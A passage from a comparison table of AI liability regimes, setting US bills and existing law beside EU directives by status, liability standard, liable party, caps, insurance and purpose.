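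| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Negligence, broken promises and strict liability for defects | Developer, or deployer if the developer can't pay | None | None, apart from the deployer's own money | Compensation |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Introduced by 1 October 2026 | Recklessness, or failure to set reasonable limits | Developers and users | Unclear | Unclear | Deterrence |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Strict liability | Developer | Unclear | Unclear | Both, within limits |
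| Senate leaders' proposal | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Developer | Would override state AI laws | Unclear | Deterrence |
| Existing US law, which the administration prefers | In force | Mainly negligence and product defects | Unsettled for rogue agents | No general cap | None | Deterrence, in Bessent's argument |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Strict liability for defects | Manufacturer, and sometimes importers or sellers | No cap, but a defence for undiscoverable defects | Optional national schemes | Compensation |
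| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Fault, with easier proof | Whoever was at fault | None | None, but a later review of insurance | Compensation |
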